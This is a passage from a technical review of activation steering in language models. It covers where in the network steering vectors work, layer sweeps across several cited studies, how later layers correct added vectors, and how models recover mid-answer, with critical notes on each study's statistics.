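A fair comparison requires the same protocol at every layer. Researchers compute a new vector for each layer, because a concept's direction changes with depth, and measure the average change in some score $s$ over $N$ prompts:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[s\big(y_i^{\text{steered at }\ell}\big) - s\big(y_i^{\text{unsteered}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the model's answer to prompt $i$. For joy, $s$ could be the probability of joy according to a separate emotion classifier.

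Besides measuring the joy score, a sweep should check that the text stays fluent, because a model that writes nothing but "joy joy joy" might score well. It also needs a control with random vectors of the same length, because almost any large disturbance changes the text. If a random vector raises the joy score as much as the joy vector does, the layer is sensitive to disturbance but not steerable in the intended sense.

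The strength must be comparable too. Because the stream grows with depth, a vector of fixed length is a weaker push in later layers, so some researchers scale it to the stream:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\, v_\ell, \qquad \lVert v_\ell\rVert = 1$$

The same model can have different best layers for fixed and for scaled vectors.

Researchers usually start by steering the middle layers, a habit that goes back to two methods from 2023. Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which adds a vector at a chosen layer. Rimsky and colleagues extended it to contrastive activation addition (CAA), where the vector is the difference of means over many pairs of contrasting examples. In both methods, the researcher chooses the layer.

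### Emotion steering in three multimodal models

People who choose a steering layer by probing accuracy assume that the most readable layer is also the most steerable. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on three models that process text, audio and images in one residual stream: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (28 layers), Phi-4-Multimodal (32 layers) and MiniCPM-o-4.5 (36 layers).

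They collected 375 samples, 25 for each combination of five emotions and three types of input. At each layer, they subtracted the mean activation of neutral samples from that of samples with an emotion, removed the two directions along which activations varied most overall, and scaled the result to length 1. They then added this vector to the residual stream at 12% of the stream's length while the model answered neutral prompts. A small emotion classifier scored the answers.

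The most detailed sweep covers all 28 layers of Qwen, with three emotions, two strengths, 20 prompts and five random seeds, for 16,800 texts in total. Wang and colleagues count layers from zero, so L27 is the last one. Steering had almost no effect in L0 to L5 and in L25 to L27, even though the probe performed best at L27. Steering raised the classifier's probability most at L18 for joy (by 0.194), L17 for anger (0.079) and L20 for sadness (0.040).

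| Model | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | L27 (100% of depth) | L20 (74%) | 7 layers | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | L25 (81%) | L15 (48%) | 10 layers | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | L10 (29%) | L19 (54%) | 9 layers | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues announced in advance that they would count probing and steering as dissociated if the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30 or if their peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was not below 0.30. Layers with better probing accuracy also tended to be somewhat better for steering, so probing accuracy can help to rule out poor layers even if it doesn't peak at the best layer for steering.

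The distance between peaks also exaggerates the disagreement in Qwen. The probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy at L20, and its accuracy changes little from there to L27. A researcher who chose the first layer on this plateau, instead of the layer with the highest accuracy, would have picked one of the best layers for steering.

The probing curve for Qwen shows the average accuracy on text of probes trained on audio and on images. Accuracy peaked at about 56%, compared with 20% for guessing. The curve is evidence about where the model represents emotions similarly across types of input. A probe trained and tested on text, which most researchers would use to choose a layer for steering text, could peak at a different layer.

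The steering peaks are also uncertain, especially for the weaker emotions. In a smaller experiment with 30 prompts, the 95% interval for joy at L27 extended about 0.10 to either side. If the noise in the sweep was similar, 100 texts per layer would give a standard error of about 0.03. The highest of 28 layers would then reach roughly 0.06 by chance, even if steering had no effect at any layer. The peak for sadness, 0.040, is below this level, while anger is slightly above it and joy is well above it.

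### How much the choice of layer matters

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the middle of Qwen was about 26 times as effective as steering at the best probing layer. The figure comes from the smaller experiment, in which only the choice of layers differed between these three conditions:

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10, L14, L18 and L22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
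| L18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| L27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The ratio of 26 (0.549/0.021) compares four layers with one. With one layer on each side, the ratio is $0.152/0.021$, or about 7. Neither ratio is well determined, because the effect at L27 is indistinguishable from zero. If its true value were 0.128, the top of the interval, the ratios would fall to about 4 and 1.2. The interval for L18 also just includes zero, so the evidence that a vector at this layer works comes mainly from the full sweep. The comparison with random vectors also supports this, since the joy vector did better than a random one by 0.219 at L18 but no better at L27.

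Wang and colleagues' claim that the position of the layers explains more of the gap than their number holds only when the effects are compared as ratios. Moving from L27 to L18 multiplies the effect by 7, and adding three more layers multiplies it by a further 3.6. In absolute terms, the move adds 0.131 and the extra layers add 0.397, three times as much. Steering four layers also disturbs the model more, because each of the four injections is as strong as the single one. A cleaner comparison would also steer four late layers, or give L18 a stronger vector.

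Steering two layers together often had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. This happened in eight of twelve selected pairs for joy and seven of twelve for anger, and the strongest pairs again came from L14 to L22. The layers may reinforce each other, but the score alone could also produce this pattern, because a small push may leave the wording unchanged while a push twice as strong replaces a neutral word with a cheerful one.

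Steering the four layers did not destroy the model's abilities. GPT-5.5 rated the fluency of its texts almost the same as before, although perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text, rose from 5.6 to 8.4. GPT-5.5 also served as an independent judge on 150 prompts. It confirmed the effect on joy (+0.246) but found effects of only about 0.02 for sadness and anger, so the study's main result applies to joy more than to emotions in general.

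### An explanation from the logit lens

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to track the word for the target emotion in 90 runs of Qwen, to explain why steering peaks where it does. The word's median rank in the vocabulary was around 10,000 up to L22, then jumped to first or second at L23. They conclude that steering works best around L19, the probe levels off at L20, and the output word is fixed at L23. On this account, steering succeeds while the representation is stable but the output word is not yet fixed.

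The order of the first two events is doubtful, because the steering peak is at L18, L19 or L20 in different parts of the analysis. Wang and colleagues predicted in advance that the peak would lie within four layers of the commitment at L23, which holds for L19 and L20 but not for L18. The failure at L27 also has a simpler explanation. No layer follows L27, so a vector added to its output can only change the token scores directly. Wang and colleagues measured the timing only in Qwen, so it is unknown whether the other models follow the same sequence.

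They also proposed a formula in which steerability depends on two factors, how readable the concept is and how many layers remain:

$$\mathrm{steer}(\ell) \propto \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{probe}(\ell) - \theta\big)\cdot\max\big(0,\ \ell_{\max} - \ell - \tau\big)$$

The first factor is zero until probing accuracy exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The second factor shrinks with every layer and reaches zero when only $\tau$ layers remain. Steering fails at early layers because the concept is not yet readable, and at late layers because too little of the network is left to process the change.

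Wang and colleagues fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The formula put the peak at the right layer in Qwen and one layer too late in Phi-4. This is weak support, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and only one peak to match per model. In MiniCPM, the formula put the peak at layer 10 instead of layer 19.

No choice of $\theta$ and $\tau$ could have avoided this error. At any layer after the one where probing accuracy peaks, accuracy is no higher and fewer layers remain, so neither factor can be larger than it was at the peak. The formula therefore cannot place the steering peak after the probing peak. If MiniCPM's steering peak is real, something other than readability and remaining depth must affect steering in that model. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor that depends on the architecture.

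### Is there a band common to all models?

The best steering layers in the three models lie between 48% and 74% of the depth, while the best probing layers range from 29% to 100%. Wang and colleagues infer that the steering band is the same across architectures and recommend choosing a layer at about 50% to 75% of the depth.

MiniCPM gives little support to the claim of a common band, because it barely responded to steering. With vectors at four layers spread across its middle and later part, joy rose by only 0.022, and the interval includes zero. A sweep has a highest point even if the whole curve is noise, so MiniCPM's peak could be noise too. The evidence for a common band therefore comes mainly from Qwen and Phi-4, whose peaks are a quarter of the depth apart. Phi-4, at least, responded clearly, since steering at four layers raised joy by 0.415.

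Even if the three peaks were reliable, they would be weak evidence for a narrow band. Three depths drawn at random all fall within a band of width $w$ with probability $3w^2 - 2w^3$, which is about 17% for the observed width of 0.26. The results make the very first and last layers poor candidates, but testing the narrower band would require many more models.

### Variation between behaviours and models

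Other behaviours can be steered at layers outside this band. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models towards positive sentiment, contradicting a user's misconceptions (the opposite of sycophancy), replying respectfully to provocative prompts, and refusing harmful requests. They tested three layers for each model and behaviour.

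They mainly wanted to know why CAA vectors often push a model the wrong way. They measured how much the output changes when the vector is changed slightly along different directions. The effect is large and differs from input to input along "sharp" directions, while it is small but more consistent along "flat" ones. To compare layers, they kept only the part of the CAA vector that lay along flat directions. They then checked how often the wanted first token, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, was less likely than an unwanted one, and counted the layer where this happened least as the best.

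| Behaviour | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 21 of 7, 14, 21 (75%) | 16 of 8, 16, 24 (50%) | 15 of 8, 15, 21 (47%) |
| Contradicting misconceptions | 14 of 10, 14, 16 (50%) | 14 of 10, 14, 16 (44%) | 19 of 19, 20, 21 (59%) |
| Respectful replies | 10 of 10, 16, 22 (36%) | 20 of 10, 12, 20 (63%) | 21 of 8, 15, 21 (66%) |
| Refusal | 20 of 10, 16, 20 (71%) | 10 of 10, 16, 20 (31%) | 8 of 8, 10, 12 (25%) |

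Each cell gives the best layer, its relative depth and the three layers tested. Azizi and colleagues label the percentage beside each best layer as the rate of wrong pushes, but in ten of twelve cases it equals the layer's relative depth, so the label is probably a mistake.

Seven of the twelve best layers are 50 to 75% of the way through the model, the range Wang and colleagues recommend, and the other five are earlier. In Llama, the best layer for refusal is at 31% and the best layer for respectful replies is at 63%. The best layer for refusal also varies between models, from 25% in Mistral to 71% in Qwen.

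Some of this variation comes from the choice of layers to test. In eight of the twelve cases, the best layer is the first or last of the three tested, so a better one may lie outside the range. For refusal in Mistral, for example, nobody tried a layer beyond the twelfth. The measure is also narrow, because it depends on a single token. For refusal, that token was "I", as in "I can't help with that", but many helpful answers begin with the same word.

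The quality of the vector can matter as much as the layer. When Azizi and colleagues had the models write longer answers, the ordinary CAA vector for refusal lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests instead of raising it. The rate fell from 62% without steering to between 24 and 52%, depending on the layer. They then removed the part of the vector along the 15 sharpest directions, typically 1 to 5% of its squared length. With this change, Llama refused 74 to 76% of the requests, so the choice among the tested layers hardly mattered. The layer still mattered in Mistral, where refusal rates ranged from 36 to 62%. A layer may therefore do poorly in a sweep only because the vector used there was poor.

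A broader comparison, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, asked whether published steering methods carry over to models on which nobody had tested them. They studied up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods compress a task, such as giving the capital of a country, into a vector taken from prompts with worked examples. Inserted into a prompt without examples, the vector should let the model do the task anyway. Both methods have the form

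$$h_\ell \leftarrow c\,h_\ell + \lambda v$$

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, and it is added to the stream vector ($c = 1$). A task vector is a whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the stream vector ($c = 0$), so inserting it is a form of activation patching.

Da Silva and colleagues inserted the vectors at every layer and compared the results with the model's accuracy when it was given five examples. Task vectors recovered at least 90% of that accuracy in 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with the original settings and in 52% after a search for better ones. Those figures are optimistic. For function vectors in a 32-layer model, they tried 2,048 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads and kept the best score on only 50 test items.

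The best layers varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors often worked very well at their best layer but poorly on average over all layers, so the choice of layer is especially important for them. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, did not explain which models responded. These vectors carry instructions for a task, so their best layers may not match those for sentiment or emotion. Still, these results suggest that copying a layer from one model to another is risky, even at the same relative depth.

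There may also be exceptions towards the end of the network. She, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* that emotion steering in the CrystalCoder model generally worked better in higher layers, and they steered the top ten. They multiplied their vectors by 40 at every layer instead of scaling them to the residual stream, so the vectors were probably much larger relative to the activations in early layers. This could have damaged the text when they steered early layers, making later layers look better by comparison.

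Their main finding is that steerability also depends on how long a model has trained. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, although the model could already express anger when prompted to. Testing every layer of a model early in its training might therefore reveal none where steering works.

### Steering the image tokens

The clearest counterexample to the middle-layer rule comes from LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a model that describes images. It turns an image into a series of image tokens and processes them together with the text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) computed difference-of-means vectors between pairs of image classes and added them only at the image tokens. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic.

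GPT-4o-mini rated the descriptions for coherence and for how far they had shifted towards the new class, and human ratings largely agreed with its ratings. Steering worked best in the early to middle layers and became less effective in deeper ones. Linear probes on the image tokens could identify the image's class throughout the model, so the late tokens still contained this information even though changing it there had little effect.

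The formula for attention explains how this can happen. Suppose one adds $a\,v$ to the stream at image position $j$. If normalisation and changes in the attention weights are left aside, a head in a later layer changes its contribution to text position $i$ by

$$A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\, a\,v$$

The model predicts each word from the activations at a text position, so the vector can affect the description only through such terms. If later heads give the image positions weights $A_{ij}$ close to zero, the vector has almost no effect, no matter how accurately a probe predicts the class from the activations there.

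Rajaram and colleagues tested this by setting the stream at all image tokens to zero at a given layer. In early layers this ruined the descriptions, but after layer 12 it had almost no effect on their coherence. By then, the needed image information has apparently moved to the text positions. A description can be coherent and still be wrong about the image, so the test is not conclusive alone. But together with the decline in steering, it is good evidence that the later layers hardly use the image tokens.

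The explanation depends on position rather than anything specific to images, so it should also apply to plain text. In Qwen, Wang and colleagues added their vectors at the end of the prompt and at each token the model generated. With an image as input, steering L10 to L22 still raised joy by 0.334. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B have little influence on later positions. A vector added only to the prompt should therefore stop working at an earlier layer than one added to every new token, because the model has to carry its effect from the prompt to the answer.

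### When middle layers work best

The evidence for the rule is strongest for vectors that change the tone or behaviour of a text and are added at the positions where the model is writing. In open-weight models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, most of the best layers for this kind of steering lie between a quarter and three quarters of the depth. That range is a reasonable place to begin a sweep, but it covers half the network. These layers are also only the best of those tested, and several studies tested few.

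For vectors added at earlier positions, such as image tokens or a prompt, the useful layers end where later positions stop getting information from the earlier ones. The first layers are worth including in a sweep for these vectors, and the second half of the model may be useless. Current evidence shows no dependable range of layers for vectors that carry a whole task. In each case, a sweep on the model being steered, with the intended vector and token positions, is better evidence than a layer number from another study.

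## Why steering fails when it comes too early or too late

A layer sweep shows where steering works, but not why it fails elsewhere. When a vector is added too early, either the text stays fluent and the vector has no visible effect, or the text becomes incoherent. When it is added too late, it may change the relative probabilities of a few tokens without changing what the text is about. Each of these results has more than one possible cause, and different causes need different remedies.

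### Six explanations and what each predicts

| Steering | Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | The concept has no usable direction yet | Probes fail at the same layers, and a stronger vector does not help |
| Too early | Later layers correct the disturbance | The vector changes the activations at first, but the change shrinks from layer to layer |
| Too early | The vector is too long for the small early stream | The text breaks down, and a shorter vector works |
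| Too early | The change damages the processing of words and grammar | The text breaks down at any strength that has an effect, and random vectors do similar damage |
| Too late | Few layers remain to act on the change | Only vectors that directly favour particular tokens have an effect |
| Too late | The next token is already settled | Steering works where the model is undecided and fails where one token is far ahead |

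When steering fails at an early layer, checking whether the text stays fluent can help identify the cause. The text should stay fluent if the feature's direction does not yet exist at that layer, or if later layers correct the change. It should become less fluent if the vector is too large or disrupts basic processing. A joy score alone can't distinguish these cases because it is low in all of them. More than one cause can also apply at once, since a vector at layer 2 may both point in a poor direction and be too long.

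### How a disturbance travels through the layers

Let $d_\ell$ be the difference between the steered and the unsteered residual stream after layer $\ell$. Where researchers add the vector, $d_\ell = a\,v$. The next layer passes this difference on, and its own update also changes because it receives a different input:

$$d_{\ell+1} = d_\ell + \mathrm{block}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell + d_\ell) - \mathrm{block}_{\ell+1}(h_\ell)$$

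If the disturbance is small, the change in the update is roughly proportional to it:

$$d_{\ell+1} \approx (I + J_\ell)\,d_\ell$$

Here $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of the next block's update with respect to its input. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the part that the stream carries forward, and $J_\ell$ for the layer's reaction. (The equation follows a single token position and leaves out what attention carries to others.)

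In the simplest case, the reaction points along the disturbance itself, so that $J_\ell d_\ell = \lambda d_\ell$. Each layer then multiplies the disturbance by $1 + \lambda$. Two invented cases over 20 layers show how much a modest reaction matters:

- If each layer removes 20% of what it receives, $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, so about 1% of the vector is left.
- If each layer adds 5%, $1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$, so the vector arrives 2.7 times as long as it started.

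The linear equation can be very accurate for small disturbances. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, estimated the Jacobians of three GPT-2 models for given prompts and compressed them to 32 dimensions. They used these to predict how far adding a small vector at each layer would move the final activation along the direction for a concept such as toxicity, irony or sentiment. When they added the vectors in the full model, the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.77 in the smallest model, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. They did not test large vectors, and they measured effects on the final activation, not on the text.

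### The same vector in a short and a long stream

Csordás and colleagues explain why the residual stream grows with depth. In an untrained model, normalisation gives the output of every attention step and every MLP the same expected length, so the stream keeps growing while each update stays the same size. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most models train with weight decay, which discourages this by penalising large weights. In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew rapidly and the updates more slowly.

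Suppose the residual stream has length 20 in an early layer and 200 in a late one, and we add a vector of length 10 at right angles to it.

| | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 20 | 200 |
| Vector relative to the stream | 50% | 5% |
| Angle by which the stream turns | 27° | 3° |
| Loss of existing content after normalisation | 11% | 0.1% |

The last row follows from the normalisation before each attention step and MLP. The early stream now has length $\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22.4$. Normalisation returns it to the standard size, so the original contents shrink to $20/22.4 \approx 89\%$ of the size they would have had without steering. The next block therefore receives weaker information about the actual words, along with a strong steering signal.

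The stream's growth also makes a disturbance fade, even if no layer corrects it. If no layer reacts to the early vector, its length is still 10 when the stream reaches 200, but its share has dropped from 50% to 5%. Even the vector that grows by 5% per layer would end at about 27, or 13% of the stream. Because normalisation divides by the stream's length, a disturbance of fixed size changes a block's input half as much when the stream doubles. An experiment on correction therefore has to show that the disturbance fades faster than it would from dilution alone.

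### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

Layers partly cancel each other's updates even without steering. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded every layer's update on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text and computed the cosine between the updates of each pair of layers. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Updates from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed the same way. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the network and absent in GPT-2 and Phi.

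A cosine of −0.2 is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors typically have a cosine within 0.016 of zero. Updates do not point in random directions, so the researchers also compared updates from neighbouring layers on different tokens. Those cosines averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. In OLMo 7B, the effect was absent after 5% of training and began to appear after 21%.

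If two neighbouring updates have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one cancels 20% of the earlier one. The invented case also had 20% removal, but here it happens only once. Later layers do not oppose the original update, so about 80% of it would survive, not 1%.

To test whether a layer reacts to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied a layer's update by a factor between 0 and 2 before passing it on. The next layer's opposition to the update grew roughly linearly with this factor. When they removed the update, the next layer often added something in the direction of the missing update. One possible cause they mention is that blocks cannot detect the length of the stream and may overshoot. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the opposition persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalisation differently.

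The correction removes some directions of the earlier layer's update and amplifies others. For 50 pairs of neighbouring layers with strong opposition, the researchers computed the Jacobian of the later layer and replaced it with its symmetric part, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$. Each eigenvector $q$ of this matrix is a direction with a reaction strength $\lambda$, and the layer multiplies the component along $q$ by $1 + \lambda$. Among the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's update, which together accounted for at least 15% of its variance, the strengths clustered around −1, which removes the component, and 0.5, which increases it by half. In pairs without opposition, most strengths were close to zero.

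Some of this apparent erasure could be rotation, because the symmetric part shows only what happens along $q$, and the layer may also write at right angles to it. A feature that moves from one direction to another would count as corrected, even though the model has kept it. The linear approximation is also accurate only for small changes. Its error was about 5% for changes of up to a tenth of the earlier layer's update, and steering vectors are often much larger than that.

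The correction seems to saturate at larger sizes, with the opposition beginning to weaken once the earlier update reaches two or three times its normal length. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering can need extreme strengths, such as the ten times a feature's highest natural value that Templeton and colleagues used in an earlier study of Claude 3 Sonnet, but they did not test the link. They amplified updates that the model produced itself, and a layer may react differently to a vector from outside. The saturation curve also does not show how much of the update the next layer removes, because a cosine measures only direction.

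The proposed reason for the correction, still only a hypothesis, is that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, after gathering more context, removes the ones that don't fit. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer would keep only the right one. If this is correct, the next layer should counteract steering more strongly when the concept contradicts the text than when it suits it.

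### What happens to a steered signal

Two studies followed an added vector through the layers. The clearer case comes from diffusion language models, which start with an answer made entirely of masks, or blanks, and fill in some at each step instead of writing from left to right. The share of blanks already filled, $\tau$, measures the model's progress. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) showed that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, represent $\tau$ internally even though they don't receive it as an input.

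They averaged the activations at each layer for 100 values of $\tau$. To make the model behave as if it were at another stage, they subtracted the average for the current value and added the one for the target:

$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_{\text{current}} + \mu_{\text{target}}$$

The vector is thus the size of a difference that occurs naturally at that layer. After it was added at layer 6 of LLaDA's 32 layers, a probe at each later layer measured $\tau$ in the steered and unsteered runs. The two readings converged with depth and were almost the same in the last layers. The effects of early steering on the output were also hard to distinguish from those of a random vector of equal length.

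The best explanation for this result is that the model recomputes $\tau$ several times, which it can easily do because the blanks remain visible in the input. Two alternatives can be ruled out: a direction did exist in the early layers, since probes could read $\tau$ there, and the vector was not too long for the stream, since it had a natural size. Rotation is also unlikely, because the directions for a given value of $\tau$ were similar in most of LLaDA's layers.

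The correction was incomplete when the target was the very end of the process. A difference remained in the deepest layers, mainly at early steps, when most of the answer was still blank. The change was also largest in those cases, which fits the idea of saturation, but it is hard to separate the size of the change from the stage at which it happens. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to concepts such as sentiment, because blanks are easy to count and a change to the count contradicts plain evidence in the input.

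In a setting closer to the usual one, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026, *Stories in Space*) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10. A linear probe on layer 9 predicted these ratings well, but adding the probe's direction at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes detected the steering at the layer where it was applied, but the effect disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered every layer from the seventh to the fourteenth, the effect lasted to the output.

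Dilution can hardly explain a loss within a few layers, since the stream grows too little across them. Correction fits better and is the researchers' explanation. But a constant rate of correction does not fit the second half of the result. If every layer removed 20%, adding a vector of length $a$ at eight layers in a row would build up about $4.2a$, and the remaining 18 layers would reduce this to less than $0.1a$. So either the layers after the fourteenth removed a smaller share, or the larger signal had already led the model to write other features that lasted.

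In the same study, difference-of-means vectors changed the ratings even when the researchers added them at only one layer, so later layers do not undo all steering towards happiness. A step along a probe's weights can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, whereas later layers may process a difference between real groups of activations as an ordinary change in the story. The two kinds of vector may also have differed in effective strength. If steering at one early layer fails, it is worth trying a different vector before concluding that the layer is the problem.

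### Recovery in the middle of an answer

In all the experiments above, the correction happens within a forward pass, which is one run through the layers to predict one token (or, in a diffusion model, to fill in one set of blanks). A model can also recover later, after it has written something off-topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical tasks while steering every generated token towards an unrelated subject. Llama-3.3-70B, asked to explain how to calculate a probability, was steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation.

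Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts at explicit restarts of this kind and scored each one from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, recovered in less than 1% of their answers. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers.

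The researchers had set the strength of each vector so that first attempts scored about 30 on average. The vectors had therefore already got through the layers and derailed the text before recovery began. Recovery could use the words the model had just written, which aren't available to correction within a forward pass.

In a control experiment, the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. Off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart without the model detecting the steering vector. Steering seems to make it harder for the model both to restart and to produce a better answer when it does.

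It is less clear how the model stays on topic afterwards, since the steering vector is still active. In 447 cases of recovery, the text after the restart scored 54.5 on a separate measure of relevance. Steered text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length scored 30.4, and steered text without such a passage scored 8.7. The presence of earlier on-topic text therefore explains about half of the gain over 8.7. The rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to steering. Part of it is probably selection, since a case only counted as a recovery if the later attempt was better, and the comparison texts did not have to pass this test.

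McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80 because this gave clearer results, although their steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 50. They suspect that steering at an earlier layer leaves the model more computation to process and correct the change. They acknowledge that choosing a layer for its favourable results can introduce bias. A direction from layer 50 may also represent something different at layer 33. This mismatch did not create the recoveries, because vectors computed at the steering layer itself from the activations for Wikipedia article titles led to recovery in 3.6% of 278 answers.

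The choice of steering layer weakens the comparison between models. It was at 41% of the depth in Llama-3.3-70B and between 48 and 62% in the others. The largest model was therefore also steered earliest, so its higher recovery rate could come from its size, its training or the position of the vector. In any case, recovery is too rare to explain why steering at early layers so often has no effect.

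### What the experiments tell apart

Steering at early layers sometimes fails because later layers correct the change, at least when the model can recompute the steered quantity from its input. LLaDA is the best example because the concept was readable and the vector had a natural size. The stories experiment supports the same conclusion for a high-level concept, but only for probe directions.

Early steering can fail even without correction between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 lacks this correction, yet Nettasinghe and Joseph found that steering GPT-2-large at a single early layer was often ten or more times less efficient than the best schedule they could compute. The early concept directions may have been poor, or the disturbance may have faded in a way that comparing neighbouring updates does not show. Their measure also favours late layers, because it records movement along the concept's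 direction at the end of the network.

Oversized vectors cannot explain every early failure either. Wang and colleagues scaled their emotion vectors to 12% of the stream's length, and the first six layers of Qwen still barely responded. Oversized vectors remain a plausible cause in studies that use one fixed length for all layers. Damage to the processing of words and grammar is harder to isolate. Deleting the first layer ruins a model's predictions, so this processing is fragile, but deleting a layer is a much cruder change than adding a vector. A useful test would add concept vectors and random vectors of several lengths at each early layer and measure both fluency and the intended effect.

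The effect of steering at late layers depends on what one measures. Steering $\tau$ worked best near the end, at layer 29 of 32 in LLaDA and layer 25 of 28 in Dream. Moving $\tau$ forward made the models more confident in their predictions, and moving it back made them less confident. But in Qwen, an emotion vector at the last layer had no measurable effect. Confidence is a property of the token scores, so a late vector can change it directly, whereas a joyful answer needs suitable content over many tokens.

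At the last layer, a vector can act only through the unembedding. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the rows of $W_U$ for two tokens, and let $r$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides. If we treat $r$ as fixed, the vector changes the gap between their scores by

$$\Delta(\mathrm{logit}_A - \mathrm{logit}_B) \approx \frac{a\,(w_A - w_B)\cdot v}{r}$$

If the joy direction is nearly perpendicular to $w_A - w_B$ for all relevant tokens, adding it barely changes the logit difference between A and B, and no layers remain that could turn the direction into suitable words. One would expect this failure if steering needs further layers. If the vector instead raises A's logit by 2 relative to B's, but B leads by 6, B still wins, as one would expect if the choice is already settled. The same vector would make A the top token at a position where B leads by only 1.

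The two explanations are hard to separate in practice because both matter more closer to the output. In Qwen, the logit lens showed the emotion word jumping to the top rank shortly before the output, which is compatible with either explanation. Comparing positions where the next-token prediction is uncertain with positions where it is nearly certain, at the same late layer, would separate them. Late steering can also fail for a reason unrelated to the current token. A vector added at a late layer has little influence on later positions, so researchers must add it again at each new token to keep affecting the text.

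### Larger vectors, scaled vectors and several layers

The most common remedy for a weak effect is a larger vector. This can overcome a correction that saturates, and it can close a large gap between two tokens. If the correction does not saturate, the vector has to be impractically large. For example, if each of 20 layers removes 20% of the vector, it must start with a length of about 870 to end with a length of 10. Adding a vector that long to an early residual stream of length 20 would replace almost everything the model had computed.

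Steering too strongly can damage a model's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried ten strengths and found that the strongest ones made Llama-3.3-70B repeat itself, which also left it less able to recover. In Dream, steering $\tau$ to its highest value reduced accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 68.8% to 23.1%, largely because the model placed end-of-text tokens near the start of its answers. A moderate target of 25% reduced accuracy only to 61.5%. LLaDA lost only about three points even at the highest value.

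Scaling the vector to the stream's length keeps it from being too large in early layers and makes a sweep across layers fairer. At 12% of the stream, the vector would have length 2.4 in the early layer of our example and 24 in the late one. Scaling does not prevent later layers from correcting the change, and it cannot improve a poor direction. It also does not guarantee fluent text, since the same percentage may be harmless along one direction and disruptive along another.

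Steering at several layers restores what each layer removes. In the stories experiment, steering had no effect at one layer but a lasting effect at several. In Qwen, steering several layers raised the joy score far more than steering one did. It hardly reduced rated fluency, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Neither study compared one strong vector with several weak ones of equal total strength, so a single strong vector at one layer might have done the same damage.

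Nettasinghe and Joseph made such a comparison for GPT-2-large. If the effects of small vectors simply add up, and $g_\ell$ is the effect per unit of strength at layer $\ell$, the cheapest way to shift the final concept score by $\Delta y$ is to give each layer a strength in proportion to its effect:

$$a_\ell = \frac{\Delta y}{\sum_k g_k^2}\;g_\ell$$

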